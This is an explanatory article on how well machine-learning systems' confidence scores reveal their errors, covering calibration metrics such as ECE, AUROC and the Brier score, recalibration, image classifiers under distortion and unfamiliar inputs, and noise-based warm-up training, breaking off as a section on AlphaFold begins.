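# Does a model's confidence reveal its errors? Calibration and the detection of false outputs

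## What confidence measures and how it is tested against errors

Machine-learning systems sort photographs, predict the shapes of proteins, transcribe speech and answer questions, and some of their outputs are false. Many systems attach a number to each output, called the system's *confidence*, to indicate how likely the output is to be right. People use confidence to decide which outputs to trust when they cannot check them all. For example, a radiologist may have a queue of automated readings, or a company may send out thousands of machine-written answers a day and be able to review only a few hundred.

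To test whether confidence is a useful guide, evaluators mark each output in a set as right or wrong and compare the marks with the confidence scores. This comparison measures two properties. *Calibration* is agreement between confidence and the frequency of right outputs. In a well-calibrated system, 80% of the outputs with 80% confidence are right. *Discrimination* is how well confidence ranks right outputs above wrong ones. A system can have either property without the other, and a user who wants to find the errors needs discrimination.

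### Sources of confidence

An image classifier computes a score for each of its classes (such as "cat" or "truck") and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The largest, called the top probability, serves as its confidence in the label.

A language model writes text one *token* (a word or piece of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to each token that could come next. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer penalises long answers, so Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, use their geometric mean as the *token probability* of the whole answer. For an answer of three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the geometric mean is about 0.71, while the product is 0.36.

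Developers can also train a model to produce a confidence score. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (Roitman, 2026) surveys such models, including reward models, which score an answer instead of writing text. *Stated confidence* is simpler to obtain. A user asks a language model how sure it is, and the model replies with a word or a percentage. Finally, a user can ask a model the same question several times and count how often the answers agree.

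For language models, each of these is a family of methods. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) compared 27 methods for medical consultation, of which 10 use token probabilities, 13 use agreement between responses and four use what the model states about itself. There are also hybrids. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) tested one in which the model expresses its confidence as a digit from 0 to 9. The method averages over all ten digits, weighting each by its token probability, rather than using only the digit the model would write. The digit 0 stands for 0.05, 1 for 0.15 and so on up to 0.95 for 9.

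To test any confidence measure, researchers must mark each answer right or wrong, and they have to choose a rule for doing so. By default, Kim and Kang count an answer as right if it matches a reference answer after some text cleanup, or if one of the two contains the other. They found that in some settings the choice of rule could change whether stated confidence or token probability looked better.

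### Two systems, 1,000 answers each

Suppose two systems answer the same 1,000 questions, and each gets 800 right. System A gives every answer a confidence of 0.80. System B gives 800 of its answers a confidence of 0.95, and 740 of those are right. It gives the other 200 a confidence of 0.85, and only 60 of those are right.

The usual measure of calibration is the *expected calibration error* (ECE). It sorts the outputs into bins of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

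ECE = Σₖ (nₖ/N) · |aₖ − cₖ|

Here N is the number of outputs, nₖ is the number in bin k, aₖ is the share of those that are right, and cₖ is their average confidence. System A has one bin, with confidence 0.80 and accuracy 0.80, so its ECE is 0. System B has two bins. The upper one has confidence 0.95 and accuracy 0.925, a gap of 0.025, and the lower one has confidence 0.85 and accuracy 0.30, a gap of 0.55. Weighting each gap by its bin's share of the outputs gives System B an ECE of 0.8 × 0.025 + 0.2 × 0.55 = 0.13.

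By this measure A is perfect and B is poor. Yet A's confidence is useless for finding errors, because all 200 wrong answers carry the same number as the 800 right ones. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) captures this. Take one right output and one wrong output at random; AUROC is the chance that the right one has the higher confidence, with a tie counting half:

AUROC = (pairs with the right output higher + ½ · tied pairs) / all right–wrong pairs

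An AUROC of 1 means that every right output ranks above every wrong one, and random ranking would give 0.5. Every pair is a tie for A, so its AUROC is 0.5. B has 800 × 200 = 160,000 pairs. In 740 × 140 = 103,600 of them, the right answer is in the upper group and the wrong one is in the lower. Another 52,800 pairs are ties, and the wrong answer ranks higher in the remaining 3,600. Each tie counts as half, so B's AUROC is (103,600 + 26,400) / 160,000, or 0.81.

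A system can also be poorly calibrated and still separate its right answers from its wrong ones. If it gave 0.60 to each of its 800 right answers and 0.55 to each of its 200 wrong ones, its ECE would be 0.43, but its AUROC would be 1, and a user could reject every error by setting a threshold between the two values.

Real systems show the same split. A near-constant score like A's turns up in small language models: according to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), instruction-tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, asked for their confidence as a percentage, give a near-maximum figure more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or not. (They lack A's calibration, too, unless they happen to be right nearly always.)

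Kim and Kang found that discrimination can change while ECE stays almost the same. They tested five open language models on four question-answering datasets, kept each model's answers and the grades for those answers fixed, and changed only the text that preceded the answer when they measured its token probability. After a bare question, the average AUROC across the 20 combinations was .568, barely above chance. After the prompt that had originally produced the answer, it was .757. Average ECE only went from .309 to .308. The mean token score rose from .149 to .732, so scores that had mostly been too low became too high in all 20 combinations. ECE barely changed because it uses the size of the gap between confidence and accuracy and ignores its direction.

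### The Brier score and its three parts

The *Brier score* is the mean squared difference between confidence and result:

Brier = (1/N) Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

where pᵢ is the confidence in output i and yᵢ is 1 if the output is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower is better. System A scores 0.16. System B scores 0.1585. On this measure the two are practically level, although one of them isolates 140 of its 200 errors in a small group and the other isolates none.

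A little algebra explains the near-tie. Take a group of outputs that share the confidence c, with a share a of them right. Their mean squared error is

a(1 − c)² + (1 − a)c² = (c − a)² + a(1 − a)

The first term on the right is the squared calibration gap. It vanishes when c equals a, so a system that wants a low score does best to give the true frequency, and statisticians call a score with this property *proper*. The second term is what remains even then, the spread of results inside a group that is part right and part wrong. Averaging over all groups, and writing ā for the overall accuracy, gives the decomposition that Murphy published for weather forecasts in 1973 and that Prati and Johari (2026), in *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking*, restate for classifiers:

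Brier = ā(1 − ā) − Σₖ (nₖ/N)(aₖ − ā)² + Σₖ (nₖ/N)(cₖ − aₖ)²

*Uncertainty*, the first term, depends only on how often the system is right. *Resolution*, the second, grows as the groups differ from one another in accuracy, and it lowers the score. The last term is miscalibration, which meteorologists call reliability. (The split is exact when every output in a group has the same confidence; with bins of merely similar confidence, small extra terms appear.)

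Both systems have an uncertainty of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. A has no resolution and no miscalibration, so its Brier score is 0.16. Resolution lowers B's score by 0.0625 and miscalibration raises it by 0.061, so B's score is also close to 0.16, and neither effect can be seen from the Brier score alone.

### Withholding the doubtful outputs

In practice users act on confidence by setting a threshold and keeping only what lies above it. *Coverage* is the share of outputs that they keep, and the error rate among those is the figure they care about:

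coverage = outputs kept / all outputs

error rate = wrong outputs kept / outputs kept

A threshold of 0.90 keeps 800 of B's answers, of which 60 are wrong. Coverage drops from 100% to 80% and the error rate from 20% to 7.5%. Any threshold keeps either all of A's answers or none, and discarding 200 of them at random would still leave an expected error rate of 20%.

Plotting the error rate at every coverage gives a curve whose average height, called AURC in Kim and Kang's paper, summarizes the trade-off between coverage and error rate in one number. In their experiment, AURC fell from .496 to .392 with the same change of context that raised AUROC.

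B's curve has a floor because its most confident group contains 800 answers, all with a confidence of 0.95, and 60 of them are false. Any threshold strict enough to exclude these 60 would withhold every answer. They are *confident errors*, wrong outputs to which the system gave high confidence, and they matter more than their number suggests because a user who trusts B will pass them on.

### What recalibration can repair

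B's numbers are easy to correct by *recalibration*, which uses labelled examples after training to fit a mapping from raw confidence to observed frequency. Temperature scaling divides a network's raw scores by one fitted number, while isotonic regression fits a step curve that never falls. For B, the mapping only has to change 0.95 to 0.925 and 0.85 to 0.30.

| | System A | System B | B recalibrated |
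|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0 | 0.13 | 0 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Brier score | 0.16 | 0.1585 | 0.0975 |
| Error rate without the lower group | no lower group | 7.5% | 7.5% |
| Wrong answers at the highest confidence | 200 | 60 | 60 |

The change helps users, who had every reason to trust an answer in the lower group when it showed 0.85 and will not trust one that shows 0.30. But AUROC is the same as before, and so are the 60 confident errors, which now have a confidence of 0.925. A confidence of 0.925 on 800 answers correctly implies that 60 of them are wrong, but it cannot be used to identify which ones.

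No recalibration map, however sophisticated, can separate a right answer from a wrong one with the same score, because it must give equal inputs equal outputs. A strictly increasing map preserves the ranking of answers, and therefore AUROC. A map that merges two confidence levels loses some of the ranking. A map that reverses two levels can improve AUROC, but only if the more confident group was less often right, and each group still contains the same answers. The weather researchers Zhu and Ebert likewise say that statistical correction can in principle always repair reliability but cannot improve resolution.

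The Brier score quantifies the limit. *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* shows that the score's parts are differences between the scores of three forecasts: the original forecast, the recalibrated forecast, and a constant forecast at the base rate. For B, these scores are 0.1585, 0.0975 and 0.16. Recalibration removes 0.1585 − 0.0975 = 0.061, which is the entire miscalibration term. The remaining 0.0975 comes from groups that contain both right and wrong answers.

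Even the 0.061 depends on the frequencies 92.5% and 30% holding for the next thousand answers. They come from the same sample used to judge the map, and *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* shows that a decomposition calculated this way overstates how good a score recalibration could reach.

To lower the remainder, a system needs information that the score does not already contain. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) formalizes this by showing that a forecast that is better informed, in a precise statistical sense, improves on the resolution term. Suppose that a separate check on B's upper group flags 40 of the 60 wrong answers and 20 of the 740 right ones. Withholding those 60 answers as well leaves 740, of which 20 are wrong, and the error rate falls from 7.5% to 2.7%. The check does not have to be very accurate, but it has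 to flag different answers from the ones to which B already gave low confidence.

### Why ECE is hard to estimate

The example so far has treated frequencies as known. In practice, a tester estimates them from a sample, and the resulting ECE has errors that do not average out over repeated samples.

If each of System A's answers truly has an 80% chance of being right, its real ECE is 0. But the number right among 100 answers will seldom be exactly 80. It will differ from 80 by about three on average, so the measured ECE will typically be around 0.03. With 1,000 answers, it will typically be around 0.01. Because the formula takes the absolute gap, the estimate rises whether a sample has too many right answers or too few, so it is above zero on average even for a perfectly calibrated system.

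More bins make this worse, because each holds fewer outputs. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (Chatterjee and Barber, 2026) calculates the effect for the variant of ECE that squares the gaps. For a perfectly calibrated system with scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, K equal bins and n outputs, the estimate averages about K/(6n) when it should be 0. Ten bins and 1,000 outputs give 0.0017, or a typical gap of 0.04. Fifty bins with the same number of outputs give a typical gap of 0.09.

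Using fewer bins creates the opposite problem, because opposite errors within a bin can cancel out. For example, a model might give 500 outputs a confidence of 0.81, of which 96% are right, and another 500 a confidence of 0.89, of which 74% are right. The more confident group is less accurate, and each group's confidence is off by 0.15. But a bin from 0.8 to 0.9 holds both groups, so its average confidence and accuracy are both 0.85, and the estimated ECE is 0. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) treats sampling noise and this masking as two separate errors that an estimate has to account for. Sumler, Devlin and colleagues (2025), in *An Entropic Metric for Measuring Calibration of Machine Learning Models*, add that a bin average can also hide a single wildly wrong prediction, which in medicine may be the one that matters.

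The number of bins and sampling bias matter more when the true calibration error is small. In a test on synthetic data in *Cloud-Native Evaluation-as-a-Service* (2026), the expected calibration error (ECE) of the same set of outputs varied by up to 0.02 as the number of bins went from 5 to 50, and correcting for sampling bias lowered it by about 0.005. The ECE was above 0.4, so the outputs would be judged poorly calibrated either way. For a well-calibrated classifier, however, a variation of 0.02 would obscure a true error of 0.01.

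Chatterjee and Barber cite a proof that, without some assumption about how accuracy varies with confidence, no method can guarantee an accurate estimate of ECE, however large the sample. Accuracy might jump up and down between confidence levels that are too close together for the data to distinguish. Work from 2026 therefore tries to control whether the estimate errs high or low.

Chatterjee and Barber's measure, rankECE, doesn't use bins. It sorts the outputs by confidence, takes the difference between result and confidence for each, multiplies each difference by that of its neighbour in the list, adds up the products and divides by the number of outputs. Neighbours have almost the same confidence, so a systematic gap between result and confidence appears in both factors and remains in the product. Random variation in one result is independent of that in the next, so it cancels on average.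 The expected value of rankECE never exceeds the true squared ECE, and it falls only slightly short unless accuracy fluctuates sharply as confidence rises.

rankECE, an estimator of calibration error, was tested against binned estimates on four ready-made classifiers that judge whether an Amazon review is positive, using samples of 100 to 10,000 reviews. Using ten fixed bins worked for two of the classifiers but gave inconsistent results for the other two. Using one bin for every 20 reviews overstated the error at all sample sizes. rankECE stayed close to the reference value throughout. That value was also a binned estimate, corrected for bias and computed on 50,000 reviews, so the test is stronger evidence that rankECE matches an estimate from a much larger sample than that it matches the true calibration error.

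Calibration error is the loss that the best possible recalibration would remove, as the table above illustrates. Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026) use this fact in *V-ECE*. They fit a recalibration map on part of the data and measure how much it reduces the loss on the rest. A bad map reduces the loss too little or increases it, so on average the estimate is never higher than the true error. The older method compares confidence with frequencies fitted on the same outputs, so it counts noise as miscalibration.

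Their extension to ordinary ECE, which uses absolute gaps, only requires determining whether the true frequency at each confidence level is above or below that level. For System B it is below at both levels, so the ECE is average confidence minus overall accuracy, 0.93 − 0.80 = 0.13. The method also separates over-confidence from under-confidence, which plain ECE combines, and shows that all of B's 0.13 is over-confidence.

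Testing the method required classifiers whose true calibration error was known. A separate model was used to fit a curve from confidence to accuracy on the predictions of 176 real two-class classifiers. New labels were then drawn from that curve, so it gave the true accuracy at each confidence level. The median true expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.012. Most estimators that fit and measure on the same data overestimated the error on 69 to 98% of the draws, while versions of V-ECE overestimated it on 13 to 34%.

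The new method, V-ECE, also has drawbacks. It typically recovered 84% of the true error with absolute gaps but only 37% with squared ones. On absolute gaps, it was statistically indistinguishable from binning with equal numbers in each bin, and the older estimators were better at ranking several two-class models by calibration. The invented truth also contains any errors in the fitted curve. An estimate that errs downwards is more useful for checking whether a system is calibrated at all, because a clearly positive value is then evidence that it isn't.

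Kim and Kang found that changing the text before the answer shifted their comparison of stated confidence and token probability by .287, whereas switching between ECE estimators shifted it by only .005 to .027.

### The base rate of errors

A user who withholds outputs below a confidence threshold is running an error detector. Its *miss rate* is the share of errors it fails to flag, and its *false-alarm rate* is the share of correct outputs it flags. A threshold of 0.90 flags B's lower group of 200 outputs. It misses 60 of the 200 errors (30%) and flags 60 of the 800 correct outputs (7.5%).

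Neither rate reveals how much a flag is worth. That depends on how common errors are to begin with. If e is the share of all outputs that are wrong, m the miss rate and f the false-alarm rate, then the share of flagged outputs that really are wrong is

e(1 − m) / [e(1 − m) + (1 − e)f]

For B, with e at 20%, this is 140 out of 200, or 70%. If the same detector is used on easier questions, where only 1% of answers are wrong, and both rates stay the same, it flags 7 of the 10 errors in 1,000 answers, along with about 74 of the 990 right answers. Fewer than 9% of the flagged answers are then wrong, and a reviewer reads nearly twelve of them for each error found. If half of all answers were wrong, 90% of the flagged answers would be wrong, but so would about a quarter of the answers that weren't flagged.

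Prati and Johari prove the general result. Measures built from rates calculated separately within the right and wrong outputs, such as the miss rate, the false-alarm rate and AUROC, stay the same when the proportion of wrong outputs changes, as long as the distribution of scores within each group does not change. Measures that pool the two groups, such as the Brier score, generally change with that proportion.

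Calibration can fail when the error rate changes. Recalibrated B gave its lower group a confidence of 0.30 because 30% of those answers were right. On the easier questions, the same group would contain about 74 right answers and 7 wrong ones, so 91% would be right, but their confidence would still be 0.30. AUROC would still be 0.81. A recalibration map fitted where errors are common is therefore wrong where they are rare, even if the system ranks its answers equally well in both places. Correcting the map requires collecting new correctness labels and fitting it again.

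## Image classifiers on familiar, shifted and meaningless inputs

Image classifiers are a simple first case because every test photograph has one correct label and the classifier picks one class. Developers can adjust the classifier's top probability to roughly match how often it is right on photographs like those in the training set. The adjustment works less well on blurred or distorted photographs, and it does little to prevent confident answers on images that belong to none of the classes.

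### How training produces overconfidence

The raw scores that a classifier computes for its classes, called *logits*, can be any positive or negative numbers. A function called *softmax* turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Suppose a classifier with three classes (cat, dog and truck) outputs logits of 4, 1 and 0 for a photograph. Their exponentials are 54.6, 2.7 and 1, so the probability of "cat" is 54.6/58.3, or 0.94.

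Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the *log loss*, −ln p, where p is the probability the network assigns to the correct class. If the photograph shows a cat, the loss is 0.066. Doubling the logits to 8, 2 and 0 doesn't change the predicted label, but it raises the probability of "cat" to 0.997 and cuts the loss to 0.003. Once a network classifies nearly every training image correctly, training can therefore keep lowering the loss just by enlarging the logits.

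The harm appears on new images, because the network gets some of them wrong. If the photograph shows a dog, the same doubling raises the loss from 3.1 to 6.0. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) reports this effect in a 110-layer network trained on CIFAR-100, a set of tiny photographs in 100 classes. Late in training, the log loss on test images got worse while the test error fell from 29% to 27%. A developer who keeps the version with the fewest errors is likely to keep an overconfident one.

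Guo and colleagues also found that ECE grew as they made their networks deeper or wider. It was higher with batch normalization, which keeps the numbers inside a network in a steady range, and with less weight decay, a penalty on large weights. They did not claim that these features cause miscalibration.

### Temperature scaling

The best remedy in their tests was *temperature scaling*, which divides every logit by the same positive number T before softmax. At a temperature of 2, the logits 4, 1 and 0 become 2, 0.5 and 0, and the probability of "cat" drops from 0.94 to 0.74. The predicted class stays the same because dividing by a positive number doesn't change which logit is largest. Developers choose T by minimizing the log loss on labelled images held out from training, which takes a fraction of a second and leaves the network's weights unchanged.

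Guo and colleagues tried the method on six image datasets and several text datasets, measuring ECE with 15 bins. These are some of their image results:

| Dataset | Network | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | LeNet, 5 layers | 4.85% | 2.02% |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet, 110 layers | 16.53% | 1.26% |
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | ResNet, 110 layers | 4.60% | 0.83% |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | ResNet, 152 layers | 5.48% | 1.86% |
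| ImageNet | DenseNet, 161 layers | 6.28% | 1.99% |
| Birds (200 species) | ResNet, 50 layers | 9.19% | 1.85% |
| Street View house numbers | ResNet, 152 layers | 0.44% | 0.17% |

LeNet, a design from the 1990s, started with far better calibration on CIFAR-100 than the much deeper ResNet. The house-number classifier needed little correction because it got only about 2% of its test images wrong.

More flexible corrections did not do better on the images overall. *Matrix scaling* replaces the single temperature with a matrix of weights, which has more than 10,000 parameters for 100 classes. Fitted on 5,000 CIFAR-100 images, it raised the ECE of the 110-layer network to 25.49%. A correction that is too flexible fits chance features of the images used to fit it. The success of a single temperature also shows that most of the miscalibration was general overconfidence, spread fairly evenly over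 the outputs.

Temperature scaling acts on all the logits rather than on the top probability alone, so with three or more classes it can change which of two images has the higher confidence. If one image has logits 2, 0 and −10 and another has logits 2.8, 0 and 0, their top probabilities at a temperature of 1 are 0.88 and 0.89. At a temperature of 2 they are 0.73 and 0.67, so the first image now ranks higher. These swaps are a side effect of matching confidence to accuracy, and they may help or hurt discrimination.

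Classifiers can still make confident errors after temperature scaling. *Harnessing Adversarial Distances to Discover High-Confidence Errors* (2020) applied the method to all of its classifiers before searching for such errors, so that the search would find systematic mistakes instead of ones caused by poor calibration.

### Whether newer architectures do better

The 2017 results suggested that calibration would worsen as networks became larger and more accurate. Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues tested this on 180 image models from 16 families in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) and found no such general trend. Two designs that were new at the time, the vision transformer and the MLP-Mixer, were among the most accurate and the best calibrated. Neither relies on convolutions, the small sliding filters used in ResNets and most earlier image networks. Both kept their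 advantage after temperature scaling, so general overconfidence does not fully explain the difference.

Model size did not explain the differences in calibration between families. Within most families, larger models made fewer errors but had slightly higher calibration error. Vision transformers were still better calibrated than equally accurate models from BiT, a family of ResNets.

The amount of *pre-training*, an initial round of training on a large general collection of images, also made little difference to calibration in one BiT model. Minderer and colleagues pre-trained it on 1.3 million, 12.8 million and 300 million images, and its ECE after temperature scaling was 0.0185, 0.0182 and 0.0185 respectively. They suspect that the architecture itself matters, but they did not isolate the feature responsible.

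In their data, the number of bins also determined whether ECE rose or fell as classification error increased across the BiT models after temperature scaling. Using more bins biases ECE upward, especially for less accurate models. The comparison between families was more reliable, because the Brier score and log loss gave broadly the same results.

A user choosing between two models may have to trade accuracy against calibration. Minderer and colleagues calculated the costs of using two BiT models, a large one with an error rate 8 percentage points lower and a small one with an ECE 0.009 lower. They assumed that the user could withhold low-confidence answers at a fixed cost per answer. The large model had the lower cost at every withholding rate up to about 70%. The small advantage in calibration mattered little here compared with the large difference in accuracy, although the result could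 differ in applications with other costs.

Overconfidence remains an unsolved problem. *Socrates Loss* (Gómez-Gálvez, Olenyi and colleagues, 2026) describes deep networks as often poorly calibrated despite high accuracy, and proposes a new training loss to address this.

### Blurred and distorted photographs

Developers fit the temperature on images that resemble the training set. In use, classifiers also receive images degraded by fog, motion blur or poor compression, and the fitted temperature may be wrong for those images.

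Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, measured the effect with ResNets trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They distorted the test images in 16 ways, each at five intensities, and compared several methods of estimating confidence. These included the plain top probability, temperature scaling fitted on undistorted images, and *dropout*, which switches off random parts of a network and averages its predictions over several runs. They also averaged the probabilities of ten networks trained separately from different random starting weights, a method called an *ensemble*.

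The methods had similarly low ECE on undistorted and mildly distorted images. As the distortion grew, accuracy fell and ECE rose, markedly so for the temperature-scaled networks. Temperature scaling was still better than no correction, but ensembles and dropout tended to do better. At the higher distortion intensities, the ensembles had the best calibration and accuracy.

In a smaller experiment, Ovadia and colleagues rotated handwritten digits or moved them sideways. Every other method except the uncorrected network had a better Brier score than temperature scaling on the altered digits.

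A single temperature cannot keep a classifier calibrated through changes like these. For example, a temperature might bring average confidence to 0.90 on clean photographs, where 90% of the classifier's labels are right. If blur then cuts accuracy to 50% but average confidence only to 0.75, the classifier is overconfident by 0.25 and needs a higher temperature. How much higher depends on the kind and strength of the blur. Finding the right value requires labelled images with the same distortion, which users seldom have when they need them.

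Ensembles get their extra information from disagreement between networks. For example, ten networks that distinguish cats from dogs might disagree about a badly blurred photograph, with six giving "cat" a probability of 0.95 and the other four giving it 0.05. Each network alone is very confident, but the average probability of "cat" is 0.59. On a clear photograph of a cat, all ten would probably agree and the average would stay high.

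Ovadia and colleagues trained single networks with twice as many filters to check whether the benefit of ensembles came merely from having more parameters. On moderately and severely distorted images, the wider networks were no more accurate or better calibrated than the originals. Ensembles of five networks gave most of the gain that larger ensembles, of up to 50, did. Even five networks take several times as much computation to train and run as one, and averaging their predictions cannot reveal an error that they all share.

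When Minderer and colleagues tested their models on distorted ImageNet photographs, the calibration of the newer architectures, vision transformers and MLP-Mixers, worsened more slowly than that of the other families. In most families, larger models held their calibration better than smaller ones on these photographs, the reverse of the pattern on clean images. Models that did well on ImageNet also tended to do well on newly collected photographs, on drawings and sculptures, and on photographs chosen because an older ResNet misclassified them.

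Ovadia and colleagues had found that good calibration on clean images does not guarantee good calibration on distorted ones. This is compatible with Minderer and colleagues' result, because they compared different networks, while Ovadia and colleagues compared ways of obtaining confidence from similar networks. Choosing a better network can improve calibration on both clean and distorted images, while fitting a temperature on clean images mainly improves calibration on clean images.

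### Images with no correct label

A blurred photo of a cat still has a correct label, but random static does not, and neither does an image of a house number given to a classifier of animals and vehicles. Softmax still assigns the known classes probabilities that sum to 1, and the classifier returns one of those classes as its answer. The most useful output would be an even spread, such as 0.1 for each of ten classes, because a confidence threshold would then reject the image.

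Ovadia and colleagues trained networks on handwritten digits, then tested them on images from a separate dataset that contained none of those digits. Most of the methods they compared produced high confidence. The ranking of methods also changed with the test. When networks trained on CIFAR-10 were tested on images of house numbers, temperature scaling gave the most evenly spread probabilities, although ensembles had done better than temperature scaling on heavily distorted photographs.

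Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune had demonstrated an extreme case in *Deep Neural Networks Are Easily Fooled* (2015). They started from random images, altered them repeatedly, and kept the alterations that raised a network's confidence in a chosen class. This evolutionary search produced images that people see as static or abstract patterns and that networks labelled as digits or everyday objects with more than 99% confidence. Because the search selected for confident mistakes, it proved that such images exist. It did not measure how often an arbitrary square of static would receive high confidence. (Speech recognizers have a related fault, since some of them transcribe words from noise in which nobody spoke.)

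*Why ReLU Networks Yield High-Confidence Predictions Far Away from the Training Data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2019) gives a mathematical reason to expect high confidence far from the training data. A *ReLU* is a unit, common in image networks, that passes positive numbers on unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. As long as the same units stay on and the rest stay off, the network is a linear function plus a constant. The number of on-off patterns is finite.

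Now multiply an input by a growing number α. The input moves outward along a straight line, and beyond some point the on-off pattern stops changing. From there on, each logit has the form

zₖ(α) = αvₖ + bₖ

where vₖ and bₖ are fixed numbers for class k. The class with the largest vₖ eventually pulls ahead, and its lead over every other class grows in proportion to α. Softmax turns an ever larger lead into a probability ever closer to 1. The only exceptions are directions in which two or more classes tie for the largest vₖ.

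For example, if the three logits are 4α, α and 0, the top probability is 0.94 at α = 1, 0.997 at α = 2 and 0.9999 at α = 3, although the input looks no more like a cat. Temperature scaling only delays this effect. With a temperature of 2, the classifier reaches 0.94 at α = 2 instead of α = 1. At any fixed temperature, its confidence still approaches 1 as α grows.

Pixel values have a minimum and a maximum, so no real image lies infinitely far away, and the theorem does not establish how confident a network will be about a particular square of static. The proof also requires a piecewise linear network, so it does not directly apply to vision transformers, which contain other operations. To partly remedy overconfidence, Hein and colleagues added noise images to the training set and penalized high confidence on them and on nearby images. This lowered confidence on unfamiliar images while largely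 preserving accuracy on the original task.

### Detectors of unfamiliar inputs

A system can also use a score to decide separately whether an image is familiar enough to classify. The simplest detector, which Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed as a baseline in 2017, reuses the top probability as this score and rejects images below a threshold. It fails on the images just described because the network assigns them meaningless labels with high confidence.

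The *energy score*, which Liu, Wang and colleagues introduced for this purpose in 2020, keeps information that softmax discards. In its simplest form it is

S = ln Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

with a low value as the sign of an unfamiliar image. (The energy itself is −S.) Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so logits of 4, 1 and 0 give the same top probability as logits of 14, 11 and 10, namely 0.94. Their values of S are 4.07 and 14.07. Training tends to produce larger logits for familiar images, and a detector that uses S can exploit this where the top probability cannot.

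However, the same argument about ReLU networks applies to the energy score. With logits of 4α, α and 0, S is about 4 at α = 1 and about 12 at α = 3, so the more distant input looks more familiar.

A third type of detector measures distance. Before the last layer, a network represents each image as a list of numbers, its *features*. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018) calculated the average features of each class and then measured how far a new image lay from the nearest average:

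D = minₖ (h − μₖ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (h − μₖ)

Here h is the new image's features, μₖ is the average for class k, and C describes how features vary within classes. In effect, the formula divides by that variation, so an unusual value counts for more in a feature that varies little.

Suppose cat photographs cluster around a value of 10 on some feature, and larger values favour "cat" over the other classes. An image with a value of 30 would receive a higher probability of "cat" than a typical cat photograph, but its distance from the cluster would show that it is unfamiliar. This method fails when an unfamiliar image has nearly the same features as a familiar one. That can easily happen, because training preserves the features that separate the known classes from each other and may discard those that separate them from everything else.

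These detectors are hard to compare fairly. Ovadia and colleagues point out that some rely on a known set of foreign images, and others are trained with an extra "none of the above" class. A detector with such help may do well on the foreign images its developers anticipated and poorly on others. Even a perfect detector of foreign images would not catch the errors a classifier makes on ordinary photographs.

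Another approach is to train a *density model*, which learns how likely each possible image is under the training data, and reject unlikely images. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues showed in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2019) that this can fail badly. Their density models, trained on CIFAR-10 photographs of animals and vehicles, rated images of house numbers as more likely than the CIFAR-10 images, including the ones in the training set.

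The result is less paradoxical than it sounds, because an image can have a high density under a model that would almost never generate it. A colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers. If those numbers followed independent standard normal distributions, the density would be highest at the centre, where every number is zero and the image is blank, but nearly all samples would lie about √3,072, or 55, units away. Nalisnick and colleagues traced part of their result to a similar cause. House-number images vary less in their pixel values than CIFAR-10 photographs and lie, in a sense, inside the range that the photographs cover.

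### Training on random noise

KAIST (2026), a South Korean technical university, reports that a team under Jong-Seok Lee reduced a classifier's overconfidence on unfamiliar images by making the margins between classes wider and more gently sloped. Others leave the trained classifier unchanged and add a second model to estimate uncertainty. Barker, Bethell and Gerasimou (2026) use noise to train such a model in *Gradual Uncertainty Refinement via Noise-Driven Curriculum*, and report better results than existing methods on a range of benchmarks.

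*Brain-Inspired Warm-Up Training with Random Noise for Uncertainty Calibration*, from a different KAIST group, proposes briefly training a network on noise before it receives any real data. The paper appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* on 9 April 2026, with Jeonghwan Cheon as first author. The group had already used the basic method to speed up learning (Cheon, Lee and Paik, 2024). They paired images of random noise with random labels, trained a network on the pairs, and then trained it on data as usual.

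Training on random noise with random labels can teach a network to be less confident. Log loss penalizes confident wrong guesses, and no guess can beat chance when the labels are random. With ten equally common labels, a network reaches the lowest possible average loss on fresh noise, ln 10 or about 2.3, only by giving every class a probability of 0.1. Before any training, a network's random starting weights can produce high confidence. Cheon and Paik reported in a 2024 preprint that noise training brought this initial confidence down to chance, and that confidence then stayed closer to accuracy during training on real data and was lower on unfamiliar images.

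In its announcement, *AI Learns to Say "I'm Not Sure"* (2026), KAIST expects the method to apply to the initialization of nearly all deep learning models. This forecast warrants caution because, although the warm-up changes where training starts, ordinary training still lowers the log loss by enlarging the logits once the predicted labels are right. How much of the early benefit survives may therefore depend on how long a network trains and how much data it has.

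Pre-training on real photographs is an alternative to the noise warm-up. *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019) found that it at least halved root-mean-square calibration error on every dataset tested, compared with training from scratch. On CIFAR-100, the average gap between confidence and accuracy shrank by a factor of 4.1. Adding temperature scaling on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, lowered the root-mean-square calibration error further, from 4.15 to 3.55. Noise doesn't have to be collected, so it could be useful where suitable photographs are scarce. For a developer who already uses a pre-trained network and fits a temperature, the warm-up matters only if it improves on those two steps, especially on distorted and unfamiliar images.

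## AlphaFold's confidence scores and invented protein structure

AlphaFold is a family of systems from Google DeepMind that predict the shapes of proteins. It outputs the positions of thousands of atoms and scores different parts of each prediction separately, whereas an image classifier gives one confidence for one label. Biologists use the scores to decide which parts to trust, since one part may be nearly exact while another is invented.

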